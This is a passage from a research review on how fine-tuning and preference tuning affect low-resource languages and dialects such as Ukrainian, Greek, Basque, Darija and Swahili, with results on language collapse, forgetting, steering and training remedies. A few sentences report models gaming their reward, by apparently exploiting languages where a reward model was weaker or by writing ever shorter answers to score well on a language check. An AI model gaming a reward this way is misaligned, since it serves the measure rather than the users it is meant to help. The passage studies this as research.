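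The model's score of 62.5% is 8.7 points higher than before training, so it got better at mathematics while still writing in Ukrainian. The paper describes the result as a trade-off between accuracy and language, which is true if the alternative is a model that solves the problem in English. But the additional gain from answering in English may be worth little to a pupil in Kyiv who needs to follow the working.

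Adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian training problems left no Ukrainian in the model's output, but adding Korean, Chinese and English problems together kept the output 79.6% Ukrainian, with accuracy at 63.5%. Perhaps the English problems taught the model to associate English answers with English questions, but no run tested this by adding English alone.

The language measure classifies words by script, a weakness that matters for smaller languages. It would count Russian words as Ukrainian because both languages use Cyrillic. The 99.3% for Qwen could therefore include some Russian, and a reward based on this measure would score Russian as highly as Ukrainian. It would also give credit for answering a Darija question in standard Arabic.

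The paper also reports that collapse is difficult to reverse, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used a different model, a Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1 that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. When they trained it on the Korean problems, the share of Korean words fell steeply. However, they rewarded only correct answers, the same incentive that produced the original collapse. A fair test would be to train the collapsed Llama model with the language bonus, which they didn't report doing.

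### What this leaves for preference data

These experiments support the last link in the claim about preference tuning, that training for approval moves a model towards whatever earns approval. They also show that a model can drift without the second and third links. No rater took part in the Ukrainian training, and the program didn't check which language the answers were in. Nor did the translation metric that accepted Korean in place of Chinese. So a finished model answering a Ukrainian question in English isn't by itself evidence that its raters couldn't read Ukrainian.

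Unnatural wording is the loss most easily attributed to SFT, at least when the training examples are translations. The evidence comes from Swedish and Norwegian, and it is somewhat uncertain because there was no control using instructions originally written in those languages. SFT can also lower general scores in many languages. The share of that drop due to SFT itself, rather than to high learning rates or large amounts of data, varies between studies, but CapTrack's matched runs suggest it is substantial.

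The losses attributable to preference data are smaller. They include the roughly 9% multilingual drop after DPO in CapTrack and the increase in wrong-language responses and stray words after preference tuning in the Command R ablation. Both look like side effects of training on other material. CroCo shows that DPO can avoid such losses when it uses comparisons between the model's own answers in the relevant languages and the reward model is reasonably good.

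These studies still don't show that preference tuning is harmless in low-resource languages. The formula predicts harm when the reward model or raters prefer a more common variety and the model already writes that variety some of the time. None of the studies used a reward model or raters known to have this preference, and their preference tuning was mostly DPO rather than RLHF.

The stages also affect one another. After English-only SFT, Command R answered only about half of its Arabic prompts entirely in Arabic. If that model were then trained with a reward for correctness alone, there would be far more English to reinforce than there was in Llama's responses to Ukrainian prompts. SFT would have done only part of the damage, but it would have made the rest much more likely.

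## Is the ability erased, or still there but unused?

After training that rewarded only correct answers, Llama wrote almost no Ukrainian. It may have lost the ability or only stopped using it, and the attempt to reverse this kind of drift didn't show which.

To help tell whether tuning erased a skill or left it unused, a tester can put worked examples in the prompt, draw many samples, retrain the model a little, or change its internal activations while it writes. If the skill comes back, tuning hadn't erased it, unless the test itself taught the skill. Failing to recover the skill doesn't prove it was erased, since a better prompt might still have worked.

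### Examples and repeated samples

A few worked examples can't teach a model a whole language, so a large improvement after seeing them suggests that the model already had the skill. Five examples helped the tuned Command R+ write Arabic dialects. But examples in Darija (Moroccan Arabic) also contain words and spellings that the model can copy, so a careful tester would check whether the new answers use any that aren't in the examples.

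Repeated sampling needs no examples, but it can take many samples. If none of 1,000 samples shows the skill, that only rules out a success rate above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the earlier worked example, only one Darija answer in 13,000 was correct, so 1,000 samples would probably miss it. The method also suits writing better than multiple choice, because a model that guesses among four options will pick the right answer at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

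A model's token probabilities can show an ability that its sampled output doesn't. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at points where a token in the wrong language was among the candidates for the next token. The wrong-language token was the most likely candidate 56.74% of the time, so always choosing the top token wouldn't have solved the problem. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. The paper therefore proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages without changing the model's weights.

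The ability looks suppressed rather than erased, though a token in the right language isn't necessarily the right word. Blocking tokens from other languages would also do little for Darija, which shares its script and many of its words with standard Arabic.

### Retraining that can't give away the answers

Retraining is harder to interpret because it may teach the skill again. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and teaching it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new fictional people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

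To test whether the old facts had survived, they retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so this could restore the habit of answering but could not teach the model the answers it was tested on. At the end of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions was about 20% without this retraining and 96% with it.

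A language is harder to split into independent parts. Training on half of a set of Darija sentences teaches a model a good deal about the other half, because the same verb endings and spellings recur. To account for this, a tester could give the same retraining to a model that never knew Darija and compare how fast the two models improve, or test only words that the retraining text left out.

### How training can hide old knowledge

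Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear from a model's answers and then return. In their simplest model, each fact links a key (the subject) to an answer. All keys have a common part, whose strength is α. When the network learns new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

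where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all of them move together. If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, the movement favors that half, and old facts with answers in the other half vanish from the output. Even at the low point, most of those facts still ranked the correct answer first within their own half.

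The network also rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large shift common to all facts obscures the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, and further training partly reverses it. Old facts then return without any retraining on them. Later, changes to individual facts build up, and old facts are actually lost, though more slowly. Palit and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model, where removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

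English-only tuning partly resembles this setup, since its answers all come from one part of the vocabulary. A similar shift could hide a model's Korean ability while leaving it mostly intact. However, Palit and colleagues tested facts, not languages, and Darija and standard Arabic share too much vocabulary for this explanation to fit them well.

### From no Greek reasoning to 98%

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* studies Greek, a real language, though one with a fair amount of text and its own open models. The researchers started with models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that had already been tuned, though they call them base models. On 1,000 Greek questions, none of the written-out reasoning counted as Greek, which required at least 90% of its letters to be Greek. Most of it mixed Greek and Latin script within an English structure. Asking Alibaba's Qwen model to reason in Greek didn't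 help, and 72% of its reasoning was then in English.

After SFT on about 118,000 mostly Greek examples, half of them with worked reasoning, the four models reasoned in Greek on 97.4% to 98.1% of questions. That much training could have taught them the skill, so the change doesn't show whether they already had it. They might have had it even though they reasoned in Greek on none of the questions before SFT, because they always chose the most likely next token, which can hide a fairly probable alternative, and the researchers didn't try including worked examples in the prompt.

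A small grammar check suggests that the answer differs between models. A judge model rated 41 of 58 Greek responses from Qwen as grammatical before SFT and 42 after. For the older of NVIDIA's two models, the count rose from 13 of 58 to 27 of 57. Qwen seems to have been able to write Greek already and learned when to use it, whereas NVIDIA's model probably learned some Greek.

The study also found an ability that seemed erased but was still there. The researchers trained one version of Qwen to reason only in Greek, then gave it 1,000 Greek questions with an instruction to reason in English. It reasoned in English on none of them, but Qwen trained this way still reasoned in English on 99.3% of questions asked in English.

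Retraining on matched Greek and English pairs partly restored compliance with the instruction. Qwen then followed it 44.8% of the time and OpenAI's model 62.5%, but NVIDIA's two models still never did. The researchers can't rule out that the English half of the pairs simply taught the models to write English reasoning again.

Qwen kept reasoning in Greek through the later reinforcement learning. Greek reasoning ended at 98.2%, almost the same as the 98.1% in a control run with random rewards.

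### Losses that came from the test

Most of the apparent loss in these models came from answer format or scoring. In one comparison, all 12 fine-tuned versions did worse on Greek common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked for only the letter of the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

OpenAI's model lost 7.3 points across nine Greek benchmarks and 7.7 points across five English ones. The researchers then retrained it with an extra 2% of examples that showed how to finish an answer in the requested form. The English loss disappeared, and the Greek loss shrank to 3.2 points, a remainder that may be real forgetting.

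The scoring program also misread Greek numbers. In Greek, 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but the program read it as 17.5 and marked correct answers wrong for following Greek convention. The error affected only five answers, but a test in English would never have exposed it.

The researchers also trained one version of Qwen three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the add-on weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they measured. They calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version. Leaving out the examples without reasoning raised accuracy by 6.9 points, and this result was reliable because it was based on 15 separate runs.

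Three runs of one model can't establish the margin of error for every experiment, but they suggest that a change of two or three points in the Command R experiment could easily be chance. The fall in the Ukrainian share of Llama's words to 0.3% is far too large to be chance. In the Greek study, the language of the reasoning hardly varied between seeds, so it was a much steadier measure than accuracy.

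### Which answers changed?

An average can hide losses even without noise. A model that forgets 50 Darija words and learns 50 others gets the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question in almost 30 combinations of model and training. Their measure starts with *F*, the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong after it, and subtracts an estimate of lucky guesses:

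$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Here *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. A model that guesses on every four-option question before and after fine-tuning would appear to forget 19% of them, and the correction reduces this to zero.

The same correction gives a rough estimate of how much luck affected the grammar test in 101 languages. At the average accuracies for the languages with the least text, guessing afresh would by itself turn about a fifth of the right answers wrong. That is close to the 25.4% that Chen and Jumelet found for Gemma 4 31B, although Gemma's accuracy may differ from the average. A tuned model's guesses probably also resemble its base model's, which would make flips by chance rarer than this estimate.

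Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, along with clear gains in mathematics. The losses were largest in general knowledge and in "culture", a category of questions about sports and films. Larger models forgot less. The study has no results for low-resource languages, because its "language" category tests skills such as recognising sarcasm in English.

They caution that their measure may count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but the test failed to draw it out. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, and others gave a number where the test wanted a letter. A similar map of flipped questions would still be useful for Darija, because a tester could retry just those questions with examples or repeated samples.

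Harmon and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who concluded that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt rather than erasing the ability. If so, English tuning should mostly affect prompts that resemble its training data, and distant languages should lose less than English, contrary to the idea that they lose the most. This prediction fits poorly with the tuned Llama models, which gave no answers wholly in Korean, though it may be truer of what a model knows than of the language it answers in.

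### Steering from the inside

Elozeiri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that Arabic models have unused dialect skill. They steered ALLaM and Fanar toward dialect by adding the same vector to the models' activations at every step. A constant vector can't supply the next word, so the dialect words have to come from the models' own weights.

The table compares AL-QASIDA dialect scores for the models' normal answers, their answers when the prompt explicitly asked for the dialect, and their answers under steering. In all three cases, users wrote in the dialect.

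| Model and dialect | Normal | Explicit request | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 30.6% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 16.8% | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 3.6% | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 9.4% | 26.0% | 15.6% |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.8% | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 2.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.6% | 15.8% | 4.4% |

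Explicitly asking for the dialect worked at least as well as steering in six of the eight cases, and nearly as well in a seventh. Much of the problem in Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic is therefore only a change in which variety the models use by default. Nothing worked for Fanar in Saudi Arabic. The model may lack the skill, or the classifier may recognise that dialect poorly.

A high dialect score doesn't guarantee good dialect. Elozeiri and colleagues had two annotators per dialect rate answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and authenticity, without knowing which model had written them. Steering raised ALLaM's average rating in all four dialects. But it lowered Fanar's Moroccan average from 3.01 to 2.66, because the answers sounded more Moroccan but were less fluent and coherent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the same steering raised Fanar's average from 2.94 to 4.06.

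This resembles the second link in the claim about preference tuning, where a judge approves of text because it looks like the right dialect. It also leaves unclear how well Fanar knows Moroccan. The model may know Moroccan words without being able to combine them well, or the steering may have disrupted skills it has.

The researchers also tried rescaling just the few neurons most closely associated with a dialect. When the prompts were in standard Arabic, this produced no dialect at all, although adding the vector did produce it. A tester who had only rescaled neurons might have concluded that the model had lost the ability.

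### The right idea in the wrong words

A model might also work out the right content and then fail to put it into the language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tested this with 400 words, which two tuned models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to translate from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. They used a technique called the logit lens, which turns a model's internal state at an earlier layer into text, as if the model had stopped there. If the right concept appeared at an earlier layer in any language except the source, they counted the rest of the failure as one of translation:

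$$\text{translation share} = \frac{\text{right at an earlier layer} - \text{right at the end}}{\text{wrong at the end}}$$

If a model had 75 of 100 words right at some earlier layer and 40 at the end, then 35 of its 60 final errors, or 58%, would be words it had right earlier.

Translation caused more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. From Spanish into Marathi, it caused 91.1% of Llama's failures. The pattern was different when Aya translated from Telugu, because it often failed to identify the word's meaning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was better at the final step, translation, but that step still accounted for a large share of its failures.

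The method probably overstates the barrier somewhat. A model gets credit if the right word appears at any of several layers and in any of dozens of languages, so it has many chances to match. Spanish *animal* is also an English word, so repeating the input could count as success. Sallouh and colleagues cite a warning that the logit lens can mislead on modern models. Translating single words is also much simpler than writing an answer.

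Other work also points to the last layers. Nie and colleagues used a refined version of the lens on English-centric models and found that words in the requested language normally overtake English in the last few layers, but that English stayed ahead in wrong-language responses. In ALLaM, about 70% of the neurons that Elozeiri and colleagues linked to particular varieties of Arabic were in three layers near the end.

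Base models probably share some of the tuned models' failures but not others. Llama's base models stayed in Korean or Arabic where their tuned versions switched to English, so tuning probably caused the switching. But the small Llama 3.2 base model could barely translate into Fula or Wolof, which suggests that missing vocabulary is a problem even before tuning.

Bafna and colleagues didn't test base models. Running their 400 words through the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a few examples to explain the task, would help settle the question. If the base model also reached the right concept and then missed the Marathi word, the tuned model would have inherited its failure. If the base model got the word right, tuning would have damaged or hidden the final step from concept to word.

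## Which training choices protect or improve low-resource languages?

Preference tuning has improved models' answers in many languages, including some for which the developers had no ratings. There is much less evidence for languages with little text, and one standard method made answers in them worse. Several newer remedies teach a model to avoid English, which is easier than teaching it to write well in a language such as Swahili.

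### From Okapi to Aya

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the first open attempt at RLHF in many languages, tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, BLOOM and LLaMA, in 26 languages, including Bengali, Nepali, Telugu and Kannada. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, which ChatGPT translated into English and then ranked. Naturalness was one of the ranking criteria, but ChatGPT applied it to its own English translations rather than to the original answers.

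The table shows BLOOM's average scores as a base model, after SFT alone, and after SFT and RLHF. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 31.5 → 32.3 → 34.0 | 25.1 → 24.7 → 25.6 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 43.8 → 44.5 → 46.6 | 30.3 → 31.2 → 32.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.5 → 26.9 → 27.5 | 26.7 → 26.1 → 26.1 |

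RLHF did no visible harm in the low-resource languages, but on two of the three tests BLOOM was barely better than guessing even before fine-tuning. RLHF's small advantage over SFT may also come partly from imitating fewer translations. The SFT version was trained to imitate all 158,000 translated examples, while the RLHF version was trained to imitate only 52,000 and used the remaining prompts in later stages.

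Dang and colleagues note that multilingual models without preference tuning later outperformed Okapi's, and they suspect the translated data was to blame. In their own experiment, they used the flaws of translation as a training signal. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. Cohere's Command R+ answered each prompt directly in the target language, while another Command model answered in English and the researchers machine-translated its answer. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time.

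Tuning on these pairs should move a model away from translationese, so it works against the third link in the claim, that approval goes to something more common. But Command R+ is also the better multilingual model, so the reward model may have scored its responses higher for their content.

Dang and colleagues then tuned Aya 23 8B, which had already been through SFT, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers from before and after this tuning. The table shows the tuned model's win and loss rates, averaged over 23 languages; the remaining comparisons were ties.

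| Preference data | DPO, won / lost | On-policy training, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

The best-performing model won 54.4% of its comparisons after training on ratings in only English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the other 18 languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5%. Training on English ratings alone also helped a little in the 22 other languages, so English preference training doesn't necessarily make a model worse in other languages. Knowledge scores hardly changed, though accuracy on school mathematics fell from 36.6% to 35.1% in one on-policy run.

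This is the strongest evidence that preference tuning helps across many languages, but no native speaker compared the answers. The reward model used in training agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of a separate set of comparisons, so a model trained to score well with the reward model would probably also score well with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo may also have preferred fuller answers with slightly worse grammar. Dang and colleagues didn't distinguish between dialects, so a reply in standard Arabic could win even if a user would have wanted another variety.

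The largest on-policy run got much worse after half a pass through its data, and the table reports its best point. Dang and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the model exploited languages in which the reward model was weaker, which would be an example of the second link.

### What 1,680 Basque speakers preferred

Sainz and colleagues used human evaluation in their comparison of 18 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Each version started from the English-centric base model, a base model with extra Basque pretraining, or Meta's tuned model. They trained these on different combinations of Basque text (about 3.5 billion tokens), English instructions and machine-translated Basque instructions.

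For two weeks, anyone who spoke Basque could enter a prompt, see two answers and say which had better content and which had better Basque. If the two choices conflicted, they also gave an overall preference. Most of the 1,680 participants had a university degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level. Prizes encouraged people to take part but also attracted cheats, whom the researchers tried to find and ban.

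The researchers converted the 12,890 preferences into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. The 90% margins on the language scores are about 8 to 13 points either way.

| Model | Content | Basque | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 766 | 783 | 722 |
| With Basque text and English instructions | 1,031 | 1,036 | 1,038 |
| With Basque text and Basque instructions | 1,045 | 1,034 | 1,050 |
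| With Basque text and both | 1,047 | 1,038 | 1,050 |
| 70B, with Basque text and English instructions | 1,127 | 1,083 | 1,141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,150 | 1,082 | 1,153 |
| GPT-4o | 1,183 | 1,093 | 1,188 |

If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, the 255-point improvement in the 8B model's Basque means that speakers would prefer the new version's language about 81% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the Basque text. When training included no other Basque, adding this text raised scores by more than 300 points overall. Adding instructions to the Basque text raised scores by nearly another 100 points for models built on Meta's tuned version, apparently by preserving their ability to follow instructions.

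The translated instructions didn't noticeably harm the model's Basque, whereas in the Swedish experiment, SFT on translations badly weakened the preference for natural wording. The difference may be because Sainz and colleagues mixed the instructions with real Basque text, much as Ouyang and colleagues recovered lost skills by mixing pretraining text into RLHF. Basque speakers comparing two chatbots may also have overlooked subtle translationese.

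Starting with Meta's tuned version gave better results than starting with a base model, which is evidence that Meta's tuning did no lasting damage to the model's capacity for Basque. Smaller or reversible damage is still possible, because the tuning also taught useful skills that could outweigh it. The base models may also have done worse because they learned to follow instructions from a million examples sampled from Meta's tuned model, rather than through Meta's full process.

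The tuned model got worse at English and Spanish as its Basque improved, while models that started from the English-centric base improved in all three languages, though from a lower level. Starting from the tuned model preserved more of Meta's safety training. After training on Basque text and English instructions, the model that started from the tuned version gave unsafe answers to 24% of a set of dangerous Basque prompts, compared with 44% for the one that started from the base.

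All of this concerns text and SFT, because Sainz and colleagues didn't use the Basque votes for preference tuning. They released the votes, and a developer could use the separate language ratings to train a reward model that scores the quality of the Basque itself. This would be the most direct remedy for raters who can't tell correct text from plausible text. Icelandic volunteers have given OpenAI similar feedback on GPT-4, so a small language community can supply raters. Measuring the effect of their feedback would require comparing the model's Icelandic with and without it.

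### Getting more from a hundred ratings

A language may have only a handful of people available to rate answers. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, use ratings in other languages to prepare a model to learn from very few. Ordinary joint training looks for weights ω that fit the existing languages well. Their method looks for weights that would fit each language well after one more step of training on it:

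$$\min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{languages } \ell}\Big[L_\ell\big(\omega - \alpha \nabla L_\ell(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_\ell$ is the preference loss in language ℓ, and α is the step size. The method produces a starting point from which the model can adapt quickly. It works with DPO, or with RLHF if the reward model is the part that adapts.

With 100 comparisons in the target language, win rates improved by up to 33.4% over ordinary training in experiments on models with 270 million and 7 billion parameters. The advantage persisted with more than 1,000 comparisons. One of the target languages was Romanian, which has far more text than Darija.

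Collecting a hundred comparisons is realistic, since it would take one person five to seven hours at the pace of the Norwegian annotators. But a model that learns quickly from few raters will also quickly learn any preference they share for standard Arabic.

### Marking English answers as worse

Pairs that penalise the wrong language don't need a rater, since the developer knows which answer is in English. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspected that models mix languages because SFT rewards the right answer without penalising the wrong one. They tested a method called ORPO, which adds such a penalty:

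$$-\log \pi(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{1-\pi(y)}$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the better answer. The second, weighted by λ, lowers the odds of the worse answer relative to the better one. The better answers were in Korean, and the worse ones were English versions.

The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models on about 10,000 such examples. Before this training, only 0.5% of OLMo2 7B's answers were almost entirely in Korean at a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common. The share rose to 96.8% after either ORPO or plain SFT on the same Korean answers, but only to 52.1% after DPO. ORPO's penalty reduced the model's internal preference for mixed text, but did not measurably improve its written answers compared with SFT. Neither ORPO nor SFT significantly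 lowered scores on a test of Korean knowledge.

A newer method ranks four answers instead of two. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, translated 3,000 English preference pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. For a prompt in Swahili, their order is good Swahili, good English, bad Swahili, bad English. The method, CRPO, adds up the DPO loss over all six pairs of answers:

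$$\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \Delta_{ij}\,\big[-\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on how far apart two answers should rank and where the model currently ranks them. An SFT term on the good Swahili answer makes up 80% of the total loss.

The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the tuned model's answers to those of a model trained with SFT alone. CLO is an earlier method that marks the Swahili or Bengali answer as better than the English one.

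| Model and language | SFT and DPO | CLO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Swahili | 38.1% | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Bengali | 35.7% | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Swahili | 47.0% | 44.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bengali | 36.9% | 33.3% | 55.7% |
| Mistral 7B, Swahili | 27.3% | 35.4% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Bengali | 24.6% | 18.0% | 48.6% |

DPO lost to plain SFT in all six low-resource cases. In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, it won all nine cases, with 53% to 66% of comparisons. This is some of the most direct evidence that preference tuning can harm low-resource languages while helping others.

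The labels came from the English originals, so nobody judged any Swahili, and raters who couldn't read the language can't explain the losses in it. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training when a model knows too little of the language. If they are right, the first link failed, because the base model didn't have the skill. Poor translations could also have made the better and worse answers harder to tell apart.

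The evidence also depends on an automatic judge. GPT-5 and a Skywork reward model both rated Llama 2 and Mistral worse in Swahili after DPO, but the Skywork model scored Llama 3's Swahili answers higher after DPO than after SFT. Native speakers would have to evaluate the answers to determine which judge was right.

CRPO beat DPO in every row but beat SFT in only three of the six. It also needs more computation, since each step handles four answers. CLO, which simply penalises English, was riskier. On a four-option reading test in Indonesian, Llama 3 scored 35% after CLO and 64% after DPO. In Swahili, it scored 29% after CLO and 48% after DPO.

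The best way to rank responses may depend on the language. Ranking bad Swahili responses above good English ones raised Llama 3's win rate in Swahili from 62.2% to 67.1%, but the same change lowered its win rates in the other four languages.

### Correcting one token at a time

Penalising a whole answer because of one foreign word also penalises everything the answer got right. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, instead find the first token in the wrong language and adjust the model only at that point. They take the 16 likeliest tokens there, check whether each would lead to text in the wrong language, and train with a weight for each token:

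$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i - \mu)}{Z}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $R_i$ its reward, μ the probability-weighted average reward, and *Z* a factor that makes the absolute weights add up to 1. Suppose the only candidates are a wrong-language token with a probability of 50% and two acceptable tokens with 30% and 10%. If acceptable tokens get a reward of 1 and the wrong-language token gets 0, the weights are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The acceptable tokens share the increase in their original 3-to-1 ratio, so the correction shouldn't much disturb the model's choice between them.

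Choo and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The table shows averages for the setting in which English words don't count as errors.

| Training | Answers with no wrong-language words | Accuracy on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% |

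SFT and TLPO corrected the model's language about equally well, but SFT lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and TLPO by only 0.3. Seven of the ten tests were entirely in English. On general-knowledge questions in the four target languages, SFT lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and TLPO by 0.8. Korean SFT did no harm in the ORPO experiment, so the size of the SFT loss probably depends on the data and settings.

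Removing English was harder. When any English word counted as an error, TLPO raised the share of clean answers from 63.3% to 77.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Many of the English words may have been ordinary technical terms that Korean readers wouldn't necessarily want the model to avoid.

Choo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for any other. The models' answers kept getting shorter, presumably because a short answer has fewer opportunities for error.

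### A judge with an English answer to compare

The last remedy gives the judge a reference solution in English, which it can read. In *Gained in Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems in 18 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Telugu and Bengali. After SFT on translated solutions, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. GPT-4o mini then compared every pair and picked the answer closer in meaning to the English reference. Each answer's reward combined its share of wins with points for a correct result, the right format and enough text in the right language.

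The language reward was all or nothing, with a threshold of 70%. When the researchers rewarded the exact share of text in the language, the model learned to write short answers, much as in the experiment by Choo and colleagues.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, four tests | Right language |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.8% | 78.8% |
| SFT | 21.7% | 82.1% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, no judge | 57.8% | 96.1% |
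| SFT and reinforcement learning, with judge | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen's own tuned version | 55.9% | 89.2% |

The automatic rewards produced most of the improvement. Adding the judge raised accuracy by 7 and 12 points on the two mathematics tests but lowered it by 0.6 points on reading and 2.4 on general knowledge. The trained model also did better than Qwen's own tuned version on reading in seven of eight languages outside the training data. The exception was Gujarati, where the trained model scored 19% and Qwen's version scored 31%.

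The English reference improved the judge more than the model trained with it. With the reference, the judge ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 85.8% of the time, up from 76.4%. Models trained with the reference averaged 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for those trained without it. The reference therefore helps modestly when the judge can't interpret the content.

Judging answers by how close they are to an English text may not improve style, and may even make it worse, because the judge could easily reward a literal translation. The Norwegian judges also had English references, and the trained model stayed fluent, but its Norwegian was already excellent before training. Sutawika and colleagues did not run a human study of how their model's answers read.

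### Why a language check misses a dialect

The remedies act on different links and need different kinds of knowledge about the language.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basque text | The base model has the skill | Billions of tokens of real text |
| Native ratings, with meta-learning | Raters can't tell correct from plausible | Speakers, for perhaps 100 comparisons |
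| English reference for the judge | Raters can't tell correct from plausible | Reference solutions and language identification |
| Direct answers against translated ones | Approval goes to something commoner | A model that already writes the language well |
| ORPO and CRPO | Approval goes to something commoner | Answers in two languages |
| TLPO | Training moves the model towards the commoner language | A check of each word's script |

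Ratings from native speakers are the only remedy here that depends on people who know the language, and the only one that could directly teach a model which of two Darija sentences is more natural. Language identification costs little and works well for discouraging English in responses, as the bonus for Ukrainian words showed, but it can't help the Darija speaker in Casablanca.

TLPO's language check passes a word if all its characters belong to the target language's script, so it finds no errors in a standard Arabic reply to a Darija question. TLPO skips answers without errors, so the model learns nothing from this mistake. If the user writes Darija in Latin letters and the model replies the same way, the strict version of the check would mark the reply as wrong.

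A bonus for writing in Arabic wouldn't help either, because it would raise the reward for Darija and standard Arabic equally and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

A developer could instead adapt ORPO's pairs to dialects. The better answer would be in Darija, and the worse one could be a machine translation of it into standard Arabic. No rater would have to compare them. Finding thousands of good answers in Darija is difficult, though, and Shang and colleagues had to translate many of theirs from English. A dialect classifier like the one Gollapalli and colleagues built could label a model's own answers, but it might also label garbled text as Darija if the text contained enough Moroccan words.
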